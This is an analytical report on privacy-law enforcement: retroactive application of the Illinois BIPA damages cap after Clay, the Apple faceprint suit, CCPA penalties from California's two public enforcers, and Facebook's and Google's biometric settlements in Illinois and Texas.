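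On 1 April 2026 the court ruled for the companies in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Since BIPA is a state law, the federal judges had to predict what the Illinois Supreme Court would do. They reasoned in four steps:

1. When an Illinois amendment is silent about old cases, courts ask whether it is substantive or procedural. A substantive change alters people's rights and duties and applies only to the future. A procedural change alters how courts enforce those rights and applies to pending cases too.
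2. The Illinois Supreme Court has long treated a change to the remedy for a violation as procedural, unless the change creates an entirely new remedy.
3. The legislature amended Section 20, which sets damages, and left alone Section 15, which sets out what companies must do. The new wording also concerns how much a person can recover.
4. Damages under BIPA appear to be discretionary, so plaintiffs never had a right to a particular sum that the amendment could take away.

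The workers objected that the amendment does more than limit damages, because it redefines thousands of violations as one. The court answered that the Illinois justices in *Cothron* had decided only when a claim arises under Section 15, for applying time limits. They had not interpreted the word "violation" in Section 20, even though they sometimes used "violation" and "claim" interchangeably.

This is the weakest part of the ruling. The majority in *Cothron* wrote that violations of the consent and disclosure rules "occur with every scan or transmission", which is hard to read as a remark about time limits alone. But the majority also asked legislators to clarify how to assess damages, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought it had settled the matter.

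The workers also argued that applying the cap to old cases removes the financial reason for companies to stop breaking the law. The court accepted that companies weigh costs and benefits, but said that every change in damages affects behaviour, so the workers' argument would make all such changes substantive. Applying the cap to old cases cannot alter scans that have already happened, but companies may learn from it that a legislature can reduce a large penalty before anyone has to pay it.

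The ruling seems to preserve the part of *Cothron* that helps workers meet filing deadlines. If a claim still arises at each scan, a worker whose employer first took their fingerprint 12 years ago can sue over last month's scan, but can recover only once.

### Whether Illinois courts agree

Illinois courts do not have to follow a federal court's prediction about Illinois law. Before *Clay*, state judges had mostly ruled the opposite, according to a federal ruling described in Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*. One apparent exception was *Ballard v. Freedman Seating Company*, in which Judge Catherine Schneider moved a worker's case out of a division that hears claims worth at least $30,000. Nixon Peabody's *BIPA reform bill applies to previously filed cases* (2024) infers from the transfer that she applied the cap.

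No Illinois appeals court had ruled on whether the amendment applies retroactively when the law firm Thompson Coburn commented on *Clay* in *Seventh Circuit holds BIPA damages amendment applies retroactively*. The Illinois Supreme Court could reject the Seventh Circuit's prediction in another case. Plaintiffs may therefore still be able to seek per-scan damages in state court for conduct before August 2024, even though they no longer can in federal court.

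This gives workers with older claims a new reason to prefer state court, and *Clay* may make it easier for them to get there. With one award each, even at the reckless rate, the median workplace class could claim no more than $3.9 million, below the $5 million threshold for moving a class action to federal court. A federal court generally can't hear an individual's suit under state law unless more than $75,000 is at stake, and Clay's claim is now worth at most a few thousand dollars. The Seventh Circuit noted that the lower courts may have to reconsider whether they can hear the three cases. Clay's case could end up before a state judge, who would be free to reject the Seventh Circuit's ruling.

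Lawyers nonetheless expect the decision to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). Mondaq's *BIPA amendment precluding per scan recovery held retroactive*, a defence-side commentary, says plaintiffs' lawyers had used the threat of ruinous damages to raise their demands, particularly as trial approached. But companies paid sums much closer to a per-person count. The median workplace settlement, $900 per class member, was already below the award for a single negligent violation.

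### How many people sued

The law firm Duane Morris counts new BIPA class actions in state and federal courts each year. Legal Newsline (2026) published its figures.

| Year | New class actions | Legal change during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fewer than 60 | |
| 2019 | More than 300 | *Rosenbach*: no need to prove loss |
| 2020 | More than 300 | |
| 2021 | More than 300 | |
| 2022 | 362 | |
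| 2023 | 417 | *Tims* and *Cothron* |
| 2024 | 427 | Per-person cap from 2 August |
| 2025 | 150 | First full year of the cap |

The count fell 65%, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025. Legal Newsline gives the drop as "nearly 185%", but a count cannot fall by more than 100%. The error probably came from dividing the drop of 277 by 150 instead of 427.

Lawsuits increased most in percentage terms between 2017 and 2019, the year of *Rosenbach*, when nobody yet knew how courts would count violations. *Cothron* had a smaller effect. Overstreet cited a Bloomberg Law report that filings in Illinois state courts jumped 65% in the two months after the decision, but the Duane Morris total for all of 2023 was only 15% higher than in 2022. Some lawyers may have filed sooner than they had planned.

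Duane Morris largely attributes the 2025 drop in lawsuits to the amendment and says that plaintiffs' lawyers turned to other laws that might pay better. The timing fits that explanation, as do the low fees lawyers can now expect from suing small employers. A business with 50 workers now faces about $50,000 for negligence, so a lawyer who takes a third would receive less than $17,000 for a case that may last years.

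But the amendment may not account for the whole 65% fall. Lawyers had good reason to file before the governor signed the bill in 2024, because earlier suits had a better chance of keeping per-scan damages. If they moved 100 suits forward from 2025 to 2024, the totals without that rush would be 327 and 250, a fall of only 24%. The 2024 total fits this explanation, since it was the highest in the series even though the cap applied for the last five months of the year. However, annual totals do not show how many suits arrived before August, so the size of any rush is a guess. Averaging the two years removes most of its effect and gives about 289 suits a year, 31% below 2023.

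Lawyers interviewed for Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) also attributed the slowdown partly to other factors. One plausible factor is that, after six years of large numbers of lawsuits against Illinois employers, many of the easiest targets had already settled and others had probably started handing out consent forms.

The settlement totals are weaker evidence of the Illinois amendment's effect. Companies agreed to pay $136.6 million in BIPA class settlements in 2025, down 34% from more than $206 million in 2024. But settlements in all other privacy class actions, which the amendment did not affect, fell by about 60% over the same period. One or two very large cases can also change a year's total.

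There is no full count of lawsuits for 2026 yet. Duane Morris lawyers suggested that *Clay* might discourage further suits (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). In the same month, Sidley noted that people were still filing BIPA claims frequently.

### Apple and the size of a per-person claim

The cap helps employers far more than it helps companies with millions of customers. In *Doe v. Apple*, Illinois residents are suing over the Photos app, which comes installed on iPhones, iPads and Macs. The app detects faces in a user's pictures, turns them into strings of numbers called faceprints, and uses the faceprints to group pictures of the same person. A federal judge certified the case as a class action in June 2026, and the Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal that July.

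Press reports put Apple's exposure at up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of as many as 6.5 million people (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). That is nearly twice White Castle's $17 billion, even with only one award per person. If each person appeared in 100 photos and each photo counted separately, the total would be $3.25 trillion.

The $32.5 billion is an uncertain maximum. The 6.5 million people would be about half the population of Illinois. That is conceivable for an app that scans everyone in a picture, including people who own no Apple device, but the number comes from the press, not from a court's count of the class. The total also assumes that Apple acted recklessly or intentionally, that all 6.5 million people receive an award, and that the judge grants the full amount. If Apple was merely negligent, the maximum is $6.5 billion.

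Payouts in line with past settlements would be much lower. At the $207 per person that Bloomberg Law found for the median non-workplace case, 6.5 million people would receive about $1.3 billion. At the $7 per person in Shutterfly's settlement, they would receive about $46 million.

On 30 September 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel rejected most of Apple's request to end the case without a trial. Apple does not dispute that it published no retention policy for the app's face data and obtained no written consent from Illinois users, according to Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*. It argues that faceprints are not biometric data under the act and that it does not possess them because it cannot read the encrypted copies on its servers. The judge held that encryption does not stop Apple from controlling data it syncs to those servers. She left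 for trial the questions of whether faceprints are scans of face geometry, whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls the copies that stay on users' devices.

The judge also refused to declare Apple liable, and she removed one of the three classes, whose claim rested only on cropped pictures of faces. On 19 October, AppleInsider's *Apple Photos faceprint privacy lawsuit pared down a bit, will continue* (2026) still estimated the exposure at $32.5 billion, which did not account for the smaller case. Two days later, Holland (2026) reported in *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* that Apple faces a trial unless it settles.

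## Enforcement of California's privacy law by public bodies

Californians could not bring a case like *Doe v. Apple* under the CCPA. Unless their data has been stolen, they can only complain to the attorney general or CalPrivacy, and either may decide not to act. By 17 November 2026 the two had brought at least 18 public cases under the act, 15 of them since the start of 2025.

### How a case starts

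Since July 2023 people have been able to complain to CalPrivacy through an online portal. The agency's *Enforcement Update* (2025) put the total at 8,265 complaints in September 2025. By the end of March 2026 the total was 12,546, according to *Enforcement Update* by Michael Macko, then the agency's head of enforcement (Macko, 2026). Nearly 150 complaints a week arrived between the two counts, about twice the earlier average. One complaint led to the fine against the farm-supply retailer Tractor Supply, according to CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025*.

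Few complaints lead to enforcement action. By May 2026 CalPrivacy had brought about 17 actions, five under the CCPA and a dozen or so against data brokers. That is one for every 740 complaints, but the ratio makes the agency look more passive than it is, because many people may complain about the same company and others complain about companies the law does not cover. IAPP reports that in Connecticut about a third of the first 30 or so complaints concerned exempt businesses or data.

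Complaints also miss violations that users cannot see. Anyone can notice that a website has no opt-out link, but few people can tell whether a site keeps passing their data to advertisers after they opt out. CalPrivacy therefore employs technologists, who can switch on Global Privacy Control, load a company's website and record who still receives data. Investigations can also start with staff members' own experiences as customers, according to the National Law Review.

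The attorney general relies heavily on sweeps, in which the office examines many companies in one industry at once. It looked at loyalty programmes in 2022, mobile apps and large employers in 2023, streaming services in 2024 and the location-data industry in 2025. The California Attorney General said that in the location-data sweep the office wrote to advertising networks, app providers and data brokers that appeared to be breaking the law. Sweeps can take a long time to produce a case. The streaming sweep began in January 2024 and led to settlements with Sling TV 21 months later and Disney 25 months later, according to Koley Jessen's *Lessons for Businesses From 2026's First California Privacy Enforcement Actions*.

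CalPrivacy is adding two more ways to find violations. Its executive director, Tom Kemp, told the board in May 2026 that audits of selected businesses would begin that year, according to CalPrivacy's transcript, *Meeting of the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2026). The agency has also sponsored a bill to encourage whistleblowers, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *CalPrivacy Director Discusses New Audits Division and Other 2026 Actions to Come* (2026) describes. Whistleblowers could help because an employee may know about a secret data sale that no outsider could detect.

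Macko preferred to keep the agency's priorities private so that every company would stay alert, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Leader's Goal* (2026). If companies cannot tell who is next, each may overestimate its own chance of a penalty. But a company that wants to comply also has less idea what to fix first.

### How the two enforcers divide the work

The attorney general files a complaint in state court, usually with a settlement that a judge must approve. The office can add claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and bring in local district attorneys. In the Disney case, the office argued that a company deceives people by labeling a button as an opt-out when the button only partly works. The law firm Cooley warned that this argument could double a company's liability, because one faulty button would violate two laws.

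CalPrivacy gained its enforcement powers in July 2023. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* explains that its Enforcement Division investigates and brings cases, and the agency's board decides them. In September 2025 the agency had hundreds of open investigations, most of them unknown to the companies concerned, according to Hudson Cook's *California Privacy Protection Agency Heralds a New Era of Privacy Enforcement*.

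CalPrivacy and the attorney general bring much the same kinds of cases, except that CalPrivacy handles data-broker registration. Both have pursued carmakers and businesses with broken opt-outs. CalPrivacy fined Honda and Ford on its own and supported the attorney general's case against General Motors. The two also joined the attorneys general of Colorado and Connecticut in a 2025 sweep for businesses that ignored Global Privacy Control.

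California's cases have ended in settlements, which saves the state the cost of a trial but leaves its reading of the law untested. The attorney general treats an exchange of data for "anything of value" as a sale, a reading that a court might reject. Under that reading, the cosmetics retailer Sephora sold data when it let other companies track its visitors in return for analytics and advertising. The delivery company DoorDash did so when it shared customers' details with a marketing cooperative and could then advertise to other members' customers. The settlements also have not established how to count violations, a question that Illinois courts dealt with for years.

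### Warning letters and the 30-day cure period

The attorney general brought no public case during the first two years of the CCPA. The 30-day cure period was still in force, so the office sent private letters to companies ranging from grocery stores to car manufacturers. In 2021 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75% of the businesses that received a notice acted to comply within 30 days.

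That is a high rate for simply sending letters, but it covers only companies that the office had already found. Other companies could safely wait for a letter before complying. Sephora received its letter, missed the deadline and in August 2022 became the first company to pay a penalty. It paid $1.2 million and was subject to two years of monitoring.

The requirement to give businesses notice and time to fix violations has since expired, and the DoorDash case of 2024 showed that a late fix may now do little to help a business. DoorDash had stopped selling Californians' data and asked the marketing cooperative that received it to delete what it held. By then other members had passed the data to outside businesses, including a data broker that resold it several times. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said DoorDash had not put its customers back where they would have been without the sale,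 and he warned when announcing the settlement that violations "cannot be cured".

CalPrivacy has been similarly strict. It fined PlayOn, which sells digital tickets for school sports, $1.1 million even though the company had started major repairs before it learned of the investigation, according to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations*. A company that expects a fine either way has less reason to hurry with repairs, unless the agency reduces fines for quick repairs.

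A cure period probably works better for a new law than for an old one. When Connecticut's privacy law was new, its attorney general sent ten cure notices in six months. Many recipients acted promptly, and some fixed problems that the letter had not mentioned. They may have misunderstood what the law required, but companies could hardly say the same about the CCPA after several years. A cure period also probably suits a missing consumer notice better than a sale of data, because a company can't undo the disclosure after receiving a letter.

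### The right to sue over a data breach

The CCPA's one private right of action, which covers data breaches, could produce much larger sums than the public cases have. Each victim can claim up to $799, so 100,000 victims could claim up to $79.9 million. At that maximum, claims from about 16,000 people would match the largest penalty public enforcers have obtained under the act.

Data breach claims under the CCPA are harder to prove than Illinois claims over a missing consent form. Victims must show that the stolen data was of a kind the law covers and that the company's security was unreasonable, which may require expert evidence. The CCPA also still requires a 30-day cure period for these claims.

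The drivers whose locations General Motors sold could not sue the company under the CCPA, because it had handed over the data itself. The law allows class actions over carelessly stored data but leaves enforcement against secret sales to two public offices.

### The cases so far

Lowenstein Sandler's *CCPA Enforcement Actions* lists the attorney general's first seven settlements, and InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement* gives the fines in four of CalPrivacy's early cases. Koley Jessen put the combined Ford and PlayOn fines at nearly $1.5 million. Subtracting PlayOn's share leaves just under $400,000 for Ford.

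| Date | Company | Enforcer | Amount | Main violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2022 | Sephora | Attorney general | $1.2 million | Undisclosed sale; ignored Global Privacy Control |
| Feb 2024 | DoorDash | Attorney general | $375,000 | Sale to a marketing cooperative without notice |
| Jun 2024 | Tilting Point Media | Attorney general | $500,000 | Shared children's data without a parent's consent |
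| Mar 2025 | Honda | CalPrivacy | $632,500 | Demanded too much information from people using their rights |
| May 2025 | Todd Snyder | CalPrivacy | $345,178 | Failed to oversee its opt-out tool |
| Jul 2025 | Healthline | Attorney general | $1.55 million | Broken opt-out; shared article titles that hinted at illnesses |
| Sep 2025 | Tractor Supply | CalPrivacy | $1.35 million | No effective opt-out; poor privacy notices |
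| Oct 2025 | Sling TV | Attorney general | $530,000 | Hard-to-find opt-out |
| Nov 2025 | Jam City | Attorney general | $1.4 million | No opt-out in 20 of 21 games |
| Feb 2026 | Disney | Attorney general | $2.75 million | Opt-outs worked on only one device or service |
| Feb 2026 | PlayOn | CalPrivacy | $1.1 million | Inadequate opt-out and notice |
| Feb 2026 | Ford | CalPrivacy | Just under $400,000 | Unnecessary steps in the opt-out |
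| May 2026 | General Motors | Attorney general, with others | $12.75 million | Secret sale of driving data |
| Aug 2026 | LocateSmarter | CalPrivacy | $116,490 | Late registration; demanded partial social security numbers |
| Oct 2026 | Lyft | Attorney general | $1.8 million | No opt-out inside the app |
| Nov 2026 | FedEx | CalPrivacy | $2.975 million | Denied sharing data; ignored opt-out signals |
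| Nov 2026 | Hertz | CalPrivacy | $1.55 million | Ignored opt-out signals |
| Nov 2026 | Filson | CalPrivacy | $217,987 | Systemic failures in online data sales |

The number of cases has grown each year since 2023, and the money has grown faster.

| Year | Attorney general | CalPrivacy | Total penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 0 | $1.2 million |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | $0.9 million |
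| 2025 | 3 | 3 | $5.8 million |
| 2026, to 17 November | 3 | 6 | About $23.7 million |

General Motors accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The median penalty across all 18 cases is about $1.15 million, slightly less than Sephora paid in the first case, so the main change is in the number of cases.

Lowenstein Sandler observes that the attorney general first brought cases over whether companies offered an opt-out, and later over whether the opt-out worked. Disney offered several, including a web form and an on-screen switch. According to Cooley, the form stopped Disney from selling advertisers access to a viewer on its own services but let it keep targeting that viewer elsewhere, while the switch did the reverse. Each opt-out request also applied to only one device and one service. The attorney general argued that Disney could easily have applied a request to all of a customer's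 devices, because it already linked those devices to target advertising.

FedEx had similar problems. It told customers it did not sell or share their data, but it took part in advertising that tracks people across websites. Its web form for privacy requests had no effect on that tracking, and the cookie controls that should have stopped it did not work properly, according to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). These faults suggest neglect as much as intent, though the company earned or saved money from the tracking either way.

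### The General Motors case

General Motors sells a subscription service called OnStar, which gives drivers directions and can summon an ambulance after a crash. OnStar also records where a car goes and how its owner drives. From 2020 to 2024 the company sold the names, contact details, locations and driving behaviour of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The brokers wanted to build a driver rating that insurers could use to set prices. General Motors earned about $20 million from such sales nationwide, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026).

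The company said in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data. Its internal compliance programme required it to tell customers which parties might receive their information, but it sold the data without telling them.

CalPrivacy had announced an inquiry into connected cars in 2023 and had begun talking to General Motors before the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that carmakers were sharing driving data with insurers, some of which had raised customers' premiums. The attorney general and four district attorneys opened their own investigation shortly after the report. Drivers were unlikely to complain about sales they didn't know about, and a technologist testing General Motors' website would not have seen those sales.

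The investigators found that Californians had not paid higher premiums, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. The state could still seek a penalty because the CCPA does not require financial loss. The state also accused the company of keeping data long after OnStar needed it, and the case became the attorney general's first under the act's limits on retention and reuse.

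The settlement of 8 May 2026, which needed court approval, set the penalty at $12.75 million. General Motors must delete most of its retained driving data within 180 days, unless customers expressly consent, and must ask the two brokers to delete theirs. It also agreed to stop selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies, including the brokers, for five years. According to White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors*, the sales ban has an exception for customers who consent, and the company must report on its privacy assessments every year for four years.

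The case allows a rough test of whether such a penalty deters. The break-even chance of being sanctioned is again G ÷ S, where the sanction, S, is $12.75 million. The gain from Californians' data, G, is unknown because the $20 million covers the whole country, so the result depends on California's share of that sum.

| Assumed California share | Gain (G) | Break-even chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|
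| 5% | $1 million | 8% |
| 12% | $2.4 million | 19% |
| 25% | $5 million | 39% |

California has about 12% of the US population, so the middle row is a reasonable first guess. The true share may be lower, because insurers cannot use this data to set prices in California, which presumably made Californians' data worth less to the brokers. On the 12% assumption, General Motors could expect to profit from the sales if it thought its chance of a penalty was below 19%. The calculation treats all the revenue as profit, which is roughly right for data the company had already collected.

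The five-year ban adds only a little to the sanction. If Californians' data brought in $2.4 million over about five years, losing another five years of sales would raise the total sanction to about $15.2 million and lower the break-even chance to 16%.

But General Motors could not have known in advance that the settlement would be $12.75 million. While it was selling the data, the largest CCPA penalty was Sephora's $1.2 million. If General Motors had expected to pay that much, the sales would have looked profitable even if a penalty was certain. A cautious lawyer might have looked at the legal maximum, which was then $2,500 for an unintentional violation. With 200,000 drivers and one violation each, the maximum comes to $500 million, and the chance of a penalty at which the sales break even falls to about 0.5%. The settlement was less than 3% of that $500 million.

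General Motors also sold data nationwide, so it had to weigh its full $20 million gain against sanctions from every government. California's penalty alone would not have cancelled that gain. White & Case notes that the Federal Trade Commission had already settled with the company over similar allegations and that Texas and Arkansas were still suing. The sales ended in 2024, the year of the newspaper report and two years before California's penalty, so bad publicity may have stopped them before the law did.

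### Staff and budget

CalPrivacy had 54 positions and a budget of about $15.8 million in 2025, up from just over 40 employees and $12.8 million the year before. Its budget for the year to June 2027 is $19.7 million, with authority for nine more positions (Chitambira, 2026, *Administrative & Budget Update*). Only some of these staff investigate companies, because the agency also writes regulations, runs public campaigns and operates the state's data-deletion portal.

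The number of cases grew after the staff did, with a delay. CalPrivacy could enforce the law from July 2023 but did not announce its first CCPA fine until March 2025. Since an investigation can take two years, some of the 2026 cases probably began when the agency was much smaller, and the staff it is hiring now may not affect the number of cases until 2028.

CalPrivacy's own CCPA fines in 2026 total about $6.4 million, roughly a third of its annual budget. Fines do not have to cover an enforcer's budget, because companies that obey the law are not fined. Still, a penalty of about $1 million is modest for months of work by lawyers and technologists, and the agency cannot bring many such cases at once.

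### Data brokers that fail to register

Cases against data brokers for failing to register take much less work than cases about opt-out requests. California's Delete Act requires every broker to register with CalPrivacy each January, and the registry is public. Once staff have found a broker, they need only check whether it registered on time, rather than reconstruct how its software handled thousands of requests.

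By November 2026 CalPrivacy had brought 17 actions against data brokers, having formed a strike force for them the year before. The fines are small. SalesIntel Research, in Virginia, agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late (Law360, *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*). Cybba paid $52,400 for failing to register (Paul, Weiss), and a Nevada marketing firm owed $56,600 in fines and overdue fees (Orrick, *California Privacy Protection Agency fines marketing firm for alleged unregistered data broker*, 2025). But one broker, which had advertised that it could find "scary amounts of information" about people, agreed to shut down rather than pay a large fine.

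LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, registered late and made Californians supply part of their Social Security number before they could opt out. CalPrivacy (2026) described the case as its first decision under both the CCPA and the Delete Act. A simple registration case can lead investigators to a more serious violation.

More than 575 brokers had registered by May 2026, a record, up from just over 500 in 2025. Kemp called the increase "no doubt a consequence" of the enforcement actions. Those actions probably helped, but the agency had also run a campaign before the January deadline to tell brokers about their duties. At the same meeting Drew Liebert, a board member, recalled hearing that there were "many thousands" of data brokers. If so, most are still unregistered, and the difficulty is finding them. Unregistered brokers have also had more reason to stay hidden since August 2026, when registered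 brokers had to start processing requests from the deletion portal.

### Small fines and demanding orders

The fines are tiny compared with the revenue of the largest companies. General Motors takes in well over $150 billion a year, so its record penalty equals less than an hour's sales. Lyft paid $1.8 million in October 2026 over an opt-out process that the attorney general called "cumbersome", according to Law360's *Calif. AG Hits Lyft With $1.8M Fine For Opt-Out 'Barrier'*. In the same month, Lyft agreed to pay $272.5 million to settle California's claims that it had underpaid drivers, according to Mion (2026), *Lyft agrees to $272 million settlement over California wage theft claims*. The wage settlement was about 150 times as large as the privacy fine, although a court can measure the loss from unpaid wages more readily than the loss from an obstructed opt-out, which it usually cannot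 measure at all.

A company's revenue is a poor guide to whether a fine will deter it, though, because deterrence depends on how much the violation earns. That figure is known for General Motors' data sales but not for most other companies' violations. A broken opt-out affects only the people who try to use it, so it may earn a company far less than $1 million. Macko was more concerned about the size of the fines and warned that they "could become a cost of doing business if they're not higher", White & Case reports.

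Bonta has suggested that the court orders may deter companies more than the fines do. FedEx must now list its tracking technologies every quarter, review each new one before adding it, and test whether its opt-outs work. Hertz must run similar tests on different browsers and mobile devices, and report how many opt-out requests came from browser signals, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). These duties take staff time long after the company has paid the fine, and they address the neglect that seems to have caused many of the violations.

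An order can also put pressure on a company that cannot afford a large fine. The clothing retailer Filson gave CalPrivacy confidential accounts to show that it could not afford a multimillion-dollar fine. The agency accepted $217,987 but gave Filson 30 days to stop selling data from Californians' devices to advertising companies or sharing it with them. Filson may resume only once it certifies that it has met a detailed list of requirements, including audits and staff training. It loses advertising each week it delays, so it has a reason to comply quickly however much cash it has.

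Fines and orders have had less effect on companies that regulators have not yet reached. Sephora paid in 2022 for ignoring Global Privacy Control, and the case drew attention as the first under the act. Four years later CalPrivacy fined FedEx and Hertz, two large companies that had ample opportunity to learn from the Sephora case, for ignoring the same kind of signal.

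## Private lawsuits and public enforcement compared

Illinois's biometric law, BIPA, is easier to compare with Texas's than with California's CCPA. The Illinois and Texas laws cover much the same data and require consent, but Illinois relies on private lawsuits, while in Texas only the attorney general can sue. Both laws led to cases against Facebook over the same feature, which recognised faces in users' photos. California relies mostly on public bodies, but the CCPA and BIPA cover such different conduct that their records are hard to compare.

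### The Texas and Washington laws

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures their fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, or hand or face geometry for a commercial purpose. The company must destroy the data within a year after that purpose ends. Unlike Illinois, Texas does not require written consent or a published policy. But its maximum penalty is much higher than Illinois's, at $25,000 per violation, and the money goes to the state. Since January 2026 the law has exempted the use of biometric data to develop AI systems, unless a system is used to identify a specific person.

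The Texas code lists the current chapter as a 2007 act that took effect in April 2009, about six months after BIPA. JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) dates the law to 2001, probably because the 2007 act moved an older provision. Either way, Illinois and Texas both had laws in place before Facebook introduced face tagging in 2011.

In 2017, Washington became the third state with a biometric law, according to the law firm Hunton. The Washington State Legislature's *Enrollment, disclosure, and retention of biometric identifiers* lets a company choose whether to give notice, obtain consent or offer a way to prevent later commercial use. Only the attorney general can enforce it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2017).

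Washington is therefore a poor test of public enforcement. A company can comply just by giving notice, so a small number of cases could mean that few companies broke the law. The state's attorney general has been active under other privacy laws. The office led 30 attorneys general in a case over a data breach at the insurer Premera Blue Cross, which agreed to pay the states $10 million (Frazier 2025, *Data Defenders*).

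### Facebook in Illinois

Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature scanned uploaded photos for faces and suggested whom to tag. To do so, it created and stored a template of each user's face. Illinois users sued in 2015, arguing that Facebook had never given them the notice or obtained the consent that BIPA requires.

Facebook argued unsuccessfully that its user agreement made California law apply instead of BIPA and that the users had suffered no real injury. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the users had standing and let the class action proceed. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

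The two sides then agreed to settle for $550 million, but Judge James Donato refused to approve the deal. As he recounts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), he was concerned that the sum was too far below the statutory damages, that Facebook would apparently have to change little, and that class members would give up too many other claims. Facebook added $100 million and agreed to turn face recognition off for anyone who had not opted in, and to delete class members' templates unless they expressly consented. A Facebook manager testified that the new default would apply worldwide.

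Donato approved the $650 million settlement on 26 February 2021. About 1.57 million people claimed a share, or 22% of an estimated class of 6.9 million, and each was due at least $345. In typical consumer class actions, 4% to 9% of class members claim. Facebook helped by sending notices through its own service. People who tried to leave the claims website without claiming also had to click a button to confirm that others would get their share, a step recommended by a behavioural economist.

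The class could have sought $6.9 billion for negligence, at $1,000 per person, but settled for about 9% of that. Donato thought the discount reasonable because a jury might have found that Facebook had only used photographs, which BIPA excludes, or had believed in good faith that it was obeying the law.

In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition feature and delete more than a billion face templates. The company's head of artificial intelligence cited "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules, and did not mention the lawsuit (Pesenti, *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, 2021). The settlement had not required a shutdown, and more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in to the feature. Facebook was also under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, which it had agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over other privacy violations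 (Axios, *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement over biometric data*, 2024). The Illinois suit probably contributed to the decision, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

### Facebook in Texas

Texas sued Meta, formerly Facebook, in February 2022, a year after Donato approved the Illinois settlement and about three months after the company announced it would end the feature. The Texas Attorney General called it the first lawsuit under the state's biometric law, which had been in force in its present form for nearly 13 years. According to McKool Smith, one of two private law firms that worked for the state, Texas accused Meta of capturing Texans' face data without consent, disclosing it to others and failing to destroy it.

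Texas and Meta settled shortly before a jury trial scheduled for June 2024. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years and did not admit wrongdoing, according to The Texas Lawbook. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the attorney general's office did not say where the money would go.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Facebook users | Attorney general, with two private firms |
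| Year of the suit | 2015 | 2022 |
| Time since face tagging began | About 4 years | About 11 years |
| From suit to settlement | About 5 years | About 2.5 years |
| Amount | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Amount per state resident | About $51 | About $47 |
| Lawyers' fees | $97.5 million (15%) | $136 million (10%) |
| Fees per hour of lawyers' work | About $3,200 | About $3,200 |
| Who received the rest | Mainly the 1.57 million people who claimed | The state |

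Texas obtained more than twice as much money but slightly less per resident, assuming populations of 12.8 million in Illinois and 30 million in Texas. Meta could also spread the Texas payments over five years, which makes them worth somewhat less than the same sum paid at once.

The lawyers' pay was also similar. Texas's two firms worked on contingency, so they would have received nothing if the state had lost. Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024) reports that Keller Postman worked about 28,000 hours and McKool Smith about half as many. The fees come to roughly $3,200 an hour, almost exactly the hourly rate that the Illinois users' lawyers earned for about 30,000 hours of work.

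Judge Donato had to approve the legal fees in the Illinois case. The lawyers asked for $110 million, but he reduced the award because he considered the resulting rate of $3,654 an hour unreasonable. In Texas the attorney general can set outside lawyers' fees without inviting bids or asking anyone's permission, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. Keller Postman's contract entitled it to 11% of the settlement or four times its usual hourly charges, whichever was less. The attorneys general of California and New York have signed no contingency contracts since 2015.

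Attorney General Ken Paxton told state senators that his office lacked the resources to take on such large companies alone. Chris Toth, a former director of the National Association of Attorneys General, doubted that an office with more than 700 lawyers needed so much outside help.

### Google in both states

Google settled an Illinois class action over face grouping in its Photos app for $100 million in 2022, or about $8 per resident. In May 2025 it agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion, or about $46 per resident. The sums are not directly comparable because the Texas settlement also covered claims that Google had tracked people's locations and recorded their searches in private browsing mode.

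Texas's outside firm billed $156.5 million for the Google cases, including $77.3 million for the biometric one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026). If the biometric case accounted for the same share of the settlement as it did of the bills, it brought in about $680 million, or $23 per resident, nearly three times the Illinois figure. This estimate is rough because legal bills reflect the amount of work more than the value of a claim.

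Google settled even though it had been winning in court. In January 2025, a Texas appeals court held that the company's ties to the state were too weak for Texas to sue it there over location and search data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025). Google said the claims concerned policies it had changed long before. But penalties could reach $25,000 per violation, so even a small chance of losing was a large financial risk.

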